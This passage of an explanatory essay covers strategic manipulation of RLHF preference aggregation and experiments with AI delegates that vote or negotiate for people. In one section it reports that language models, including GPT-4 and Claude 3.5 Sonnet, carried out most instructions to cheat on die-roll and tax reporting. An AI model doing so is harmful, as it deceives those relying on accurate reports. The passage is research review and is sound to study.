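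| C | 56% | 0.15 | 38% | 95% |

Strong training therefore turns a narrow Borda victory into a near-monopoly for C.

It also gives labelers the same reason to lie as voters have under the Borda count. In the earlier three-voter example, one voter defeated B by ranking it last instead of second. A labeler can do the same by marking response B as worse than responses they actually like less.

The outcome can also change when nobody lies. Suppose the comparisons include a paraphrase of B, which every voter likes slightly less than the original. B gains a point from each of the nine voters for beating its paraphrase, and now wins instead of C. The scores become 18 for B, 15 for C, 12 for A and 9 for the paraphrase. Whoever generates the responses can therefore influence the result.

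In practice, a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so its scores for different responses depend on each other. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can give the lower score to a response that every labeler prefers. The Borda count never does this, so in that case the model fails to follow the rule.

### Which rules do deployed systems use?

Halpern and colleagues report that in many prominent deployments, developers first take a majority vote on each comparison and train only on the winners. With a flexible enough reward model, this changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks options by how many rivals they beat head to head. Among the nine voters' options, C beats two rivals, B beats one and A beats none. This is the clearest case of a named voting rule in deployed models, but the rule seems to be a by-product, because developers take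 the majority vote to remove what they regard as noise.

Researchers have proposed choosing a rule deliberately. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda and collecting labels that carry more information. Another proposal, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model whose responses do as well as possible against those of any rival model. When there are a few fixed responses and no penalty for changing the model, it chooses C every time for the nine voters, and each option a third of the time for the three voters in Condorcet's cycle. People can still gain by labeling strategically. By Gibbard's theorem on lotteries, the only rule of this kind that prevents this is random dictatorship, which would not always choose C for the nine voters.

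### How much damage can one labeler do?

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who answer strategically because they care about the final model. Each of *k* labelers compares *n* pairs of responses. A response's value to a labeler is a weighted sum of its features, such as warmth or detail, and the goal is to maximise the average value to all labelers.

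They examine two methods that estimate each labeler's weights separately instead of pooling the data. One maximises the total value and the other maximises the value to the worst-off labeler. Neither is strategyproof. Their example for the first has two labelers, who could be Ola, who cares only about warmth, and Pia, who cares only about detail:

| | Warmth | Detail | Value to Ola | Value to Pia | Total |
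|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Response 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both are honest, the method picks response 1. But if Ola pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes warmth, response 1 appears to be worth nothing to her, its apparent total falls to 0.5, and she gets response 2. Requiring everyone's weight vector to have the same magnitude wouldn't stop her, because response 2 would still win by 0.53 to 0.5.

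One labeler who misreports their preferences can eliminate almost all of the value to the group. Suppose nine labelers care only about accuracy and a tenth cares only about warmth, all with a weight of 1. Response 1 has 9.9 units of accuracy. Response 2 has no accuracy, 0.01 units of warmth and 10 emojis, which nobody values. The true total value is 89.1 for response 1 and 0.01 for response 2. If the tenth labeler claims to value only emojis, with a weight of 9, response 2 appears to be worth 90 and wins. The tenth labeler gains 0.01, and the other nine lose 9.9 each.

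These numbers follow the construction in Kleine Buening and colleagues' proof. The construction works only if one labeler may claim preferences as strong as those of all the others combined, so a lower cap on the strength each labeler may claim would reduce the damage. It would not remove the incentive to lie, as Ola's case shows.

### Why strategyproof training can be costly

Strategyproof methods avoid this problem but have another. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that in the worst case, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. Their proof turns a training method into a voting rule:

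1. Take any election with *k* voters and create one response for each option. Give each response a feature that no other response has, so that a labeler's weights can express any ranking.
2. For each voter, create a labeler who values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost 0, in the order of the voter's ranking.
3. Run the training method and elect the option whose response it picks.

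If nobody can gain by lying to the training method, nobody can gain by lying in the election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the method must then have a dictator or allow at most two winners. If only two responses can win, everyone may value both at almost nothing. If there is a dictator, that person may rank X first and Y second while everyone else ranks Y first and X last. The method then picks the dictator's first choice, X, which has a total value of about 1, although Y is worth nearly *k*, the number of labelers. With 100 labelers, the group gets about 1% of the value it could have had.

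Lotteries do not help. Suppose 100 labelers each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and all share a second choice worth nearly 1 to each of them. Random dictatorship, which picks a random labeler's favourite, produces a total value of about 1, while the shared second choice would produce nearly 100. Lotteries that include votes between two fixed options also fail, because with enough options they hardly ever pick some of them, and one of those could be the shared second choice.

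The proof depends on extreme preferences, so it establishes a limit on what any method can guarantee, but not how much welfare a strategyproof method would lose with ordinary labelers.

### Taking a median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues then restrict the problem and propose a method called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most probable. The method has three steps:

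1. Estimate each labeler's weights, along with a range of other weights that fit the answers reasonably well.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. Judge every possible model by its value under the least favourable medians, and choose the one that does best.

The third step is the pessimistic part. It guards against choosing a model that looks good only because the data say little about it.

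The key assumption is that the developer can raise or lower a model's average level of any feature without affecting the others, so the achievable levels form a box (a "hyperrectangle"). The best model then has as much of a feature as possible if the labelers' median weight on it is positive, and as little as possible if it is negative. With exact weights and an odd number of labelers, this amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

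Suppose three labelers give humour weights of +2, +1 and −3. The median is +1, so the model is as funny as possible. As with the office thermostat, the third labeler can't change this by exaggerating.

Ola and Pia's choice does not satisfy the assumption, because no available response has both 0.75 units of warmth and 0.5 units of detail. If one did, they would both be happy with it and Ola would have no reason to lie. Real features often conflict like this. For example, a response cannot be both very short and very detailed. Such conflicts seem to be the biggest obstacle to using the method.

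Under the box assumption, the first error bound limits the incentive to lie. With probability at least 1 − δ,

*gain from lying ≤ constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) ÷ n)*

Here *d* is the number of features. The factor κ is large if the labeler's comparisons give little information about some of the models that training could produce. Quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler roughly halves the limit. Some incentive remains because estimation errors can turn a slightly positive median negative, and a labeler may exaggerate to prevent that.

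The second bound limits the welfare lost compared with the best model:

*loss ≤ constant × √(d × log(k/δ) ÷ k) + constant × κ\* × k × √((d + log(k/δ)) ÷ n)*

The factor κ\* depends only on how well the comparisons cover the best model. The same bound holds whether labelers are honest or all use weakly dominant strategies, because such strategies can exaggerate a weight but never reverse its sign.

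The second term is the loss caused by estimating weights from limited data, and it grows with the number of labelers. To keep this loss roughly constant when the number of labelers doubles, each labeler must make four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total.

The first term is the loss from using a median instead of a mean. It shrinks as more labelers take part, because the proof treats the median as approaching the mean. That is wrong if opinions are skewed rather than spread symmetrically around the average.

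Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants that asks its users whether they want information about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so training reduces the information that poorer students need. Suppose 80% of users give the grant information a weight of −1 and 20% give it +9. The average is +1, so including the information would raise total welfare. But the median is −1, and recruiting more users from the same population will not change that. The second bound therefore needs an extra assumption about how opinions are distributed.

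### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, divide the decision by question instead of by feature. They also assume that people value an answer by a weighted sum of its features. Once deployed, the model answers many questions that each have two possible answers, such as which of two patients should get a kidney.

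The model's impact lists how much of each feature its answers provide on average, compared with tossing a coin. A person's welfare is the sum over all features of the amount provided times the person's weight for that feature. The paper's "impact space" is the set of impacts that some model could have.

Voting separately on each question is strategyproof here under majority voting, or any other rule where an extra vote for an answer never hurts that answer. A person's welfare is a sum over questions, so their preference on one question does not depend on the answers to the others.

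Random dictatorship is one such rule, because each answer's probability equals its share of the votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that a developer can replace a lottery over separate models, one trained for each person, with a single model that gives its answers with suitable probabilities. Each person's average welfare can match what the lottery would provide, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

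Like the median, these votes ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose answer X is worth 1 more than Y to each of nine people, while Y is worth 20 more than X to a tenth. Y is better by 11 in total, but random dictatorship picks X 90% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how far random dictatorship can fall short of the best possible welfare.

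To test each method on real preferences, they estimated people's weights from four existing sets of choices and calculated the results. The table shows how much less welfare an equal-chance random dictatorship would produce than the model that maximises total welfare. The last column shows how well the estimated weights predicted choices left out of the estimation.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average size of the majority | Choices predicted correctly |
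|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 15.7% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 80% | 74.5% |
| Who receives donated food | 31.0% | 76% | 79.5% |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare (Moral Machine) | 41.8% | 71% | 60.1% |

The loss is smaller where people agree more. The Moral Machine figure is the least reliable, since a coin toss would predict half the choices correctly. Participants also had no stake in any of these calculations, so the figures estimate the loss from requiring strategyproofness but not the benefit. If people would lie to a model that maximises the total of their reported values, that model might not maximise the total of their true values either.

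Averages also hide individual losses. In the chatbot data, some people did worse than they would under a coin toss, with both random dictatorship and the model that maximised total welfare. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum could prevent this, but it lowered the average. The researchers do not prove that such a guarantee is strategyproof, and it seems to give people a reason to exaggerate the harm they would suffer.

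### Why the two papers do not contradict each other

Kleine Buening and colleagues found that strategyproof training can cause an almost total loss under the worst possible preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues found losses of 16% to 42% for four particular groups, and an almost total loss in their own worst case.

The papers also differ in what the model decides. In the proof of the 1/*k* limit, the model chooses one of many responses and labelers may rank them in any order, as in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. In impact space, every question has two answers and people's preferences about one question do not depend on the others, which rules out many preferences that the theorem assumes are possible. Voting in impact space would not be strategyproof for a resident who wants a large library only if the town also builds a car park.

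Two results on ordinary RLHF with pooled data also seem to conflict. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that if the training questions are like those the model will face, the model has the same average effect as asking a random labeler each time, so it is strategyproof if labelers always choose the answer they prefer. Kleine Buening and colleagues find that labelers can gain by manipulating how often they choose each response. These results are compatible because real labelers may not always choose the answer they prefer. Someone who slightly prefers X might choose it 60% of the time when honest, and can increase its share by choosing it every time. Pooled training therefore gives people with mild preferences a reason to exaggerate.

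This result differs from the Borda result, under which labelers can gain even if they never hesitate, because of the last step of training. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider a model that gives each answer with the probability its score predicts. A labeler who falsely marks B as worse than C then makes the model give C more often when it chooses between those two, and gains nothing in other comparisons. If the developer instead pushes the model towards the answer with the highest score, a small change in scores can change which answer wins, so a labeler can gain by falsely marking down a rival to their favorite.

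### Majorities that exaggerate

Researchers raised some of these problems before 2025. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) studies a proposal to average people's weights and have a self-driving car follow the average. The paper models this as a game in which a majority and a minority report their weights directly.

Suppose 60% of people care only about saving more lives and 40% care only about saving the young. Their weights on these two features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and every reported weight vector must have the same length. If everyone reports honestly, the average is (0.6, 0.4), so the car considers both features. If dilemmas are spread evenly over the possible trade-offs, the minority gets its way in 37% of the dilemmas where the groups disagree.

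The majority can instead report (0.745, −0.667), pretending to dislike saving the young. This cancels the minority's influence and leaves an average of (0.447, 0). The car then ignores age, and the majority wins every dispute. The minority can't improve on this with any other report of the same length. The example assumes that each group acts together, which would be hard to arrange among millions of anonymous participants but easier for organised campaigns.

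### Assistants with several people to serve

An assistance game is a model of an AI system that tries to help a person but must learn that person's goals from their behaviour. In 2020, the computer scientist Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues extended this model to several people with different goals and called the result a multi-principal assistance game. Each person may then mislead the system to get more of its help, as in the earlier example of residents who take bus trips to influence their city's network.

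Fickinger and colleagues considered people who earn rewards from their own choices while the system observes those choices. A misleading choice earns them less, so they have less incentive to deceive. Someone who must give up 1 unit of reward in each of ten rounds to mislead the system will do so only if they expect to gain more than 10 units afterwards. People who click on one of two chatbot responses give up no such reward by misleading the system.

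### Paying for honest feedback

A developer could use payments to make lying costly. In 2024, several groups of researchers adapted the VCG mechanism to the training of language models. The mechanism would charge Ola 0.5 for the loss that her lie causes Pia. Ola would gain 0.75 from response 2 and end up with 0.25, compared with 0.5 if she were honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they think payments are often impractical.

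Other schemes pay labelers for informative answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces them to work from 2004 and 2005 on getting honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. The simplest version pays people when their answers match another person's. But if 80% of labelers prefer X and a match pays $1, someone who prefers Y expects 80 cents for saying X and 20 cents for answering truthfully. The psychologist Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" of 2004 addresses this by rewarding answers that are more common than people predicted.

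A developer can also reward labelers with influence. A 2024 method gradually gives more weight to labelers who prove more accurate. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) also considers repeated feedback, and calls a method truthful if workers gain more long-term influence or payment by reporting honestly than by misreporting. Rewarding accuracy makes good sense for questions with a right answer, such as whether a piece of code works. When labelers disagree about values, someone has to decide what counts as accurate, and that decision may settle the disagreement before the labelers give any feedback.

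### Do real labelers lie?

There is little direct evidence that labelers misreport their preferences to steer a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, and Wojtowicz and colleagues treat the choices in their four datasets as honest.

Experiments show that feedback depends on more than the response being rated. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog after hearing that it was already bad, alright or good at its task. Those who thought the dog had been bad tended to praise the same step that the others tended to criticize. These trainers were probably trying to teach the dog, not to gain at anyone's expense, but a method that treats each rating as a fixed preference will still get their preferences wrong.

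*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which showing labelers a single video of an AI agent's actual behaviour significantly changed which actions they preferred. The added information may well improve their judgments, but an operator can also influence the labels by choosing the video, which Baum would count as manipulating measurement.

The closest evidence of strategic behaviour comes from the music player experiment, where people used "like" buttons more when they thought the algorithm relied on them. They did this only to shape their own recommendations. A paid labeler usually has even less reason to lie, because they are one of many and will never know whether their answers mattered. The risk is greater when a company trains on ratings from the public, because an organised group can supply many labels on a subject it cares about.

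Researchers could test this directly by assigning preferences to labelers, as in the laboratory experiments on auctions and school places. They would then train a model on the labelers' comparisons and pay the labelers according to how the model behaves.

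## Experiments with software delegates that act for individuals

A group can give each person their own program instead of training one model on everybody's preferences. Owners tell their programs what they want, and the programs vote, bid or negotiate with one another. People would need less time and skill to take part, and they might have less reason to act strategically if software did the bargaining.

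In theory, people who use software delegates can still act strategically through the instructions they give. An instruction to a delegate is a message, so the instructions, the delegates and the final vote together form a mechanism. If the mechanism doesn't involve chance, Gibbard's theorem applies, so some owner may have no instruction that is best whatever the others do. Language models usually involve some chance, but Gibbard's results on lotteries imply that few mechanisms with chance avoid this problem.

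A delegate can also vote dishonestly on behalf of an honest owner. Suppose the nine voters give honest rankings to delegates, which then vote under plurality. If the ninth voter's delegate can see how the others will vote, it serves its owner best by voting for B, even though the owner ranked C first. At least every voter would have a skilled strategist, which was not true of the parents in Boston.

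### Agents that argue over a budget

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), Anthis, Burke and colleagues tested delegates built on language models. Each agent interviews a person about a policy question, then argues for that person in a written discussion with other agents. In each round, every agent speaks once, and then a separate AI writer redrafts the policy.

In an early trial, agents acting for simulated people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. The agents agreed as soon as the procedure allowed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. They found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of policies from groups they had not joined. The researchers therefore switched to a task with real conflict, dividing a budget among four priorities. On the topic of AI and the economy, the priorities were growth, protecting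 human jobs, taxing AI companies and a universal basic income.

They measured an owner's influence by how close the final budget came to the one the owner wanted:

*similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets*

If an owner wants to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 but the group gives each priority 25, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

In nearly 6,000 discussions, again with simulated owners, the researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions. Agents had more influence when their owners told them to write more, cooperate less or state the numbers they wanted. A second experiment, using only Google's Gemini models, gave similar results:

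| Change | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Belonging to the group that sets the budget | 6.2 |
| Writing 100 words per message instead of 5 | About 3.4 |
| Being as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible | About 3.1 |
| Stating the owner's preferred numbers | 2.5 |
| Stating exaggerated numbers | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth in each round instead of first | 1.8 |
| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

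The figures for length and cooperation are extrapolated from the average effect of smaller changes. If the two effects add together, an owner who asks for long, stubborn messages gains about 6.5 points over one who asks for short, cooperative ones, which is about as much as an owner gains by belonging to the group.

Exaggerating worked no better than giving honest numbers, and in the main experiment it worked worse. Owners gained little by lying about what they wanted, but a lot by changing how their agents argued. The gains from arguing differently are still a problem for faithfulness, because two people with the same preferences can have different amounts of influence.

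The experiment measured how much one owner gains when the other agents' instructions vary at random. If every owner asked for long, stubborn messages, the advantages might cancel out. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent can speak, but they have not tested this.

### What people thought of their agents

The researchers then recruited 746 people in the United States. Each took part in three processes in random order and rated them afterwards:

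| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Argued with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview to an agent, which then argued for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one model, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

According to the paper, the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% comes from a questionnaire people filled in after each process. When people rated all three processes side by side, as in the table, the agents closed only a little over half the satisfaction gap. The remaining difference in perceived fairness between the agents and direct discussion was too small to distinguish from chance.

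Direct discussion here meant one person among four AI agents, and some participants found it hard to keep up. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans. Taking part directly changed people's preferred budgets slightly more, by 15.4 points on average, compared with 13.9 when an agent took part for them.

The researchers chose how cooperative each person's agent would be, so the study does not show whether people would manipulate their own agents, but it gives a reason to expect that they would. People with less cooperative agents preferred agents to direct discussion more strongly than the average participant did, and one participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". If owners could choose, many might ask for a tougher agent, much as Jan and Kit sent delegates more extreme than themselves. Most participants (80%) were moderately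 or extremely worried about manipulation.

### Delegates in a game of shared risk

Other experiments gave people money they could lose. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022), groups of six players start with 40 units each. In every one of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it.

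If all six give 2 units every round, they reach exactly 120 and keep 20 each. Someone who gives nothing keeps 40 if the others make up the difference, so everyone is tempted to give less.

| How the group played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people playing for themselves | 8 of 12 |
| Six delegates, chosen from five ready-made types | 13 of 15 |
| Six delegates, programmed by their owners | 7 of 8 |
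| Three people and three delegates | 11 of 16 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment, because owners choose a strategy before they see anyone hold back and cannot abandon it in anger halfway through. This could reduce the retaliation that spoiled the mechanisms with large fines.

The evidence is weak, though. Together, the groups made up only of delegates succeeded 20 times out of 23. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large between them and the groups of people playing for themselves would still occur by chance about one time in five. The groups of people playing for themselves also came from an earlier study.

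A larger experiment did not repeat the earlier success. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) put 460 people into groups of four with a target of 80 units. In the first game, 37 of the 44 groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with 42 of the 71 that programmed delegates. The difference came from groups whose members could give 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units a round. When members could give only 0, 2 or 4, delegation made no significant difference to success.

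The delegating groups were at least as generous as the others. With three choices, they gave more and on average overshot the target in the first game. They had trouble hitting the target precisely because delegates had to follow their programs, while people playing for themselves could watch the total and adjust. Some delegating groups wasted money by overshooting, and others fell just short, which is as bad as missing by a lot. Contributions were also more unequal within delegating groups.

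The risk was also different. At 90%, members of a group that gives nothing can expect to keep only 4 units each. In the 2025 experiment the risk was 50%, so giving nothing left people with 20 units on average, the same as if everyone gave their fair share. Some groups may have chosen to gamble, so missing the target does not necessarily mean they chose badly.

Delegation had one clear advantage, which appeared when the researchers unexpectedly offered a second game. People whose delegates had failed in the first game reprogrammed them to give more, whereas groups that had failed while playing for themselves tended to fail again, although there were only seven such groups.

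### Why committing to a mistake can be better than making many

In *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024) use an evolutionary model to offer another explanation for the 2022 result. They assume that people who play for themselves can make mistakes in any round, while people who delegate can make them only beforehand, because the delegate then carries out its strategy perfectly.

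Suppose people have a 10% chance of slipping on each decision. Someone playing ten rounds will follow their intended strategy in every round only 35% of the time. Someone who programs a delegate with four settings will get all four right 66% of the time, and someone who picks a ready-made delegate will pick the right one 90% of the time.

In the model, mistakes lead more players to give nothing, and groups fail more often. Groups that program their delegates do better than groups playing for themselves as long as the chance of a mistake is below about 16%. For groups using ready-made delegates, the limit is about 45%.

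The model treats a 10% chance of a mistake in one round as comparable to a 10% chance of choosing the wrong program, but nobody knows whether real people make the two mistakes equally often. Its players respond only to the previous round, so they cannot track the total and top it up near the end. Being able to do this seems to be why people playing for themselves did so well in 2025. The model also predicts that people will delegate more readily to ready-made programs, but participants in the 2022 experiment were more willing to delegate again if they had programmed the delegate themselves. In both versions, most would rather have played in person.

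### Vague instructions make dishonesty easier

The owners in these games had to specify what their delegates would do, or choose a program that did it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, compared ways of giving instructions. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves and others delegated the job to a program:

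| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By telling the program what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People who set the dial towards profit did not have to tell the program to lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes it easier to cheat without feeling dishonest.

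When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, whether they were writing to a person or a machine. Across this task and a second one about tax, four language models carried out roughly 60% to 95% of instructions to cheat fully, while human agents carried out only about 25% to 40%, even though refusing cost them money. Adding a line to the owner's message that explicitly forbade the particular lie reduced the models' compliance most. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

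These results are compatible with those of the shared-risk experiments. In the shared-risk game, delegates had no way to lie, and their generosity also helped their owners if the group reached its target. The die-roll game involved no group, and cheating was always profitable.

A collective decision can resemble either game, depending on its rule. Suppose a school authority gives each family a software delegate with a dial that runs from "report my preferences" to "get the best place". Under the Boston mechanism, many families would probably turn the dial towards "get the best place", and their delegates would misreport their preferences. Under deferred acceptance, a competent delegate would submit the family's true ranking at either setting.

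People may also treat each other worse when they know that software is deciding. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 3,552 people, who showed less fairness, trust and cooperation in two-player games when ChatGPT acted for the other person. Expected payoffs fell by about 6%, although a real person still received the delegate's winnings. There was no such loss when people did not know whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, a result also reported in the published version, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*. Disclosing delegation can therefore do harm, but hiding it would make it harder to check whether a delegate represents its owner.

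### Telling your own delegate too little

Even an honest owner may not tell a delegate everything, because explaining takes effort. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people whose delegates start with the same guess about what anyone wants. The more an owner reveals, the closer the delegate gets to the truth:

*delegate's position = weight × owner's true preference + (1 − weight) × default guess*

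The weight rises from 0 to 1 as the owner reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two positions. Each owner wants to minimize the squared distance between the decision and their own preference, plus the effort of explaining that preference.

Suppose Uma and Vik share an office, and their delegates assume that people want 20 degrees. With the cost of effort that Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, the equilibrium is:

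| Uma wants | Vik wants | Weight on each true preference | Temperature chosen | Temperature if both speak for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 17 | 0.89 | 20 | 20 |
| 23 | 23 | 0.67 | 22 | 23 |

When the two people disagree, each has to explain a lot to stop the other from pulling the temperature away from what they want, and the errors in their delegates' positions cancel out. When they agree, each relies partly on the other's explanation, and both end up colder than they want. If they could agree in advance on how much to explain, they would choose a weight of about 0.76 and get 22.3 degrees. The remaining shortfall comes from the effort of explaining, not from free-riding.

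Chen and colleagues prove that nobody reveals everything to their delegate in equilibrium, and that total dissatisfaction with the decision is never lower with delegates than when people speak for themselves. Delegates can still be worthwhile when taking part in person takes a lot of time. But the model lets people withhold information, not lie, and real owners can do both. If the decision is an average, Uma could falsely tell her delegate that she wants 26 degrees, as the workers with the thermostat could.

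### Misinforming a delegate that learns

A strategyproof rule, which is meant to remove the reason to lie, may fail to do so if the delegates learn by trial and error. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan study users who tell a learning program their preferences and then let it play a game repeatedly. They report that users can gain by misinforming their own programs in second-price auctions, where honest bidding is a dominant strategy. In first-price auctions, where bidders normally bid less than the item is worth to them, users do best to tell their programs the truth.

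In a simplified example, an item is worth 10 to Rosa and 8 to Sam, and their programs bid for such an item every day in a second-price auction. Rosa's program soon learns to bid high. Sam's program then loses whatever it bids, so a bid of 8 does no better than a bid of 3, and its bids stay scattered.

Now suppose Sam tells his program that the item is worth 12. His program learns to bid above 10, so Rosa's program now always loses and never settles on bidding her true value. If her program's bids average 6, Sam pays 6 on average for an item worth 8 to him. He would have paid 10 if her program had bid her true value.

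As in the replicator dynamics, a bad action stops lowering a program's payoff before the program has finished learning. But in a first-price auction, the programs keep getting feedback. If Rosa's program bids well below 8, Sam's can profit by outbidding it, which pushes the price up towards 8. The winner then pays roughly what the loser claimed the item was worth. The users' claims therefore work like bids in a second-price auction, so users do best by claiming their true values.

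The result depends on how the programs learn. A delegate that submitted its owner's value in the second-price auction would give the owner no reason to lie. But a rule that gives people no reason to lie when they bid for themselves can give them one when software bids for them, so a designer has to check the rule and the delegates together.

### Standing in for absent voters

Delegates could also vote on behalf of people who would otherwise abstain. *Generative AI voting* (2024) simulated this for elections and for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. The language models predicted individuals' choices imperfectly, especially in complex votes, but using them to represent abstainers could still bring the result closer to the one with full turnout.

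The voting rule made a large difference. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) summarises simulations with more than 50,000 AI voters in 363 voting scenarios. Wrong guesses affected the results less under rules designed to share the winning projects fairly among voters than under standard majority methods. This is because wrong guesses about two voters can reverse a majority vote split 51 to 49, but move only 2% of the money if the budget is divided in proportion to the votes.

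Absence causes a different problem when a group votes repeatedly under a rule that compensates people who lost earlier votes. If people miss rounds, the rule can't balance wins and losses properly. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) trained delegates on absent voters' past choices. In simulations, the delegates made the results more proportional and rarely caused an option to win that would otherwise have lost.

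These studies test how well delegates predict people's choices more than how people act strategically. Once people know that a delegate will learn from their votes, they have a new reason to vote insincerely, just as listeners changed their clicks when they thought a music player was learning from them. A delegate trained on old votes will also miss it when its owner has a change of mind, and the owner may not be there to correct it.

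### Buterin's proposal for personal voting agents

In February 2026, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed using personal AI agents to vote on members' behalf in groups that make many decisions. Members rarely have time to study every question. An agent would infer its owner's views from their writing, conversations and direct instructions, and vote accordingly. If it was unsure about an important question, it would explain the issue to its owner and ask how to vote.

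None of the experiments above tests this proposal. Anthis and colleagues' agents represented people after a short interview about a single budget. The delegates in the shared-risk games followed a few simple settings, and the absent voters were simulated. None of these studies followed people who used personal agents for months in real votes and could gain by instructing them strategically.

Having the agent ask its owner when in doubt is a sensible safeguard, but it fails when the agent confidently misreads what the owner wants. Owners may also stop checking the votes, as Hila's model of delegation predicts, and then nobody would notice the error.

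Another objection is that many agents may run on the same few models, so one model's error in interpreting a proposal could change thousands of votes at once. Someone writing a proposal could also test different wordings on the model in private until one produced a vote in favor. This is harder to do with human voters, because they don't all make the same mistakes.

Personal agents also would not change who holds the votes. In the Beanstalk attack, the borrower would still have outvoted everyone else's agents, however well informed, though the agents might have warned their owners in time to withdraw their money.
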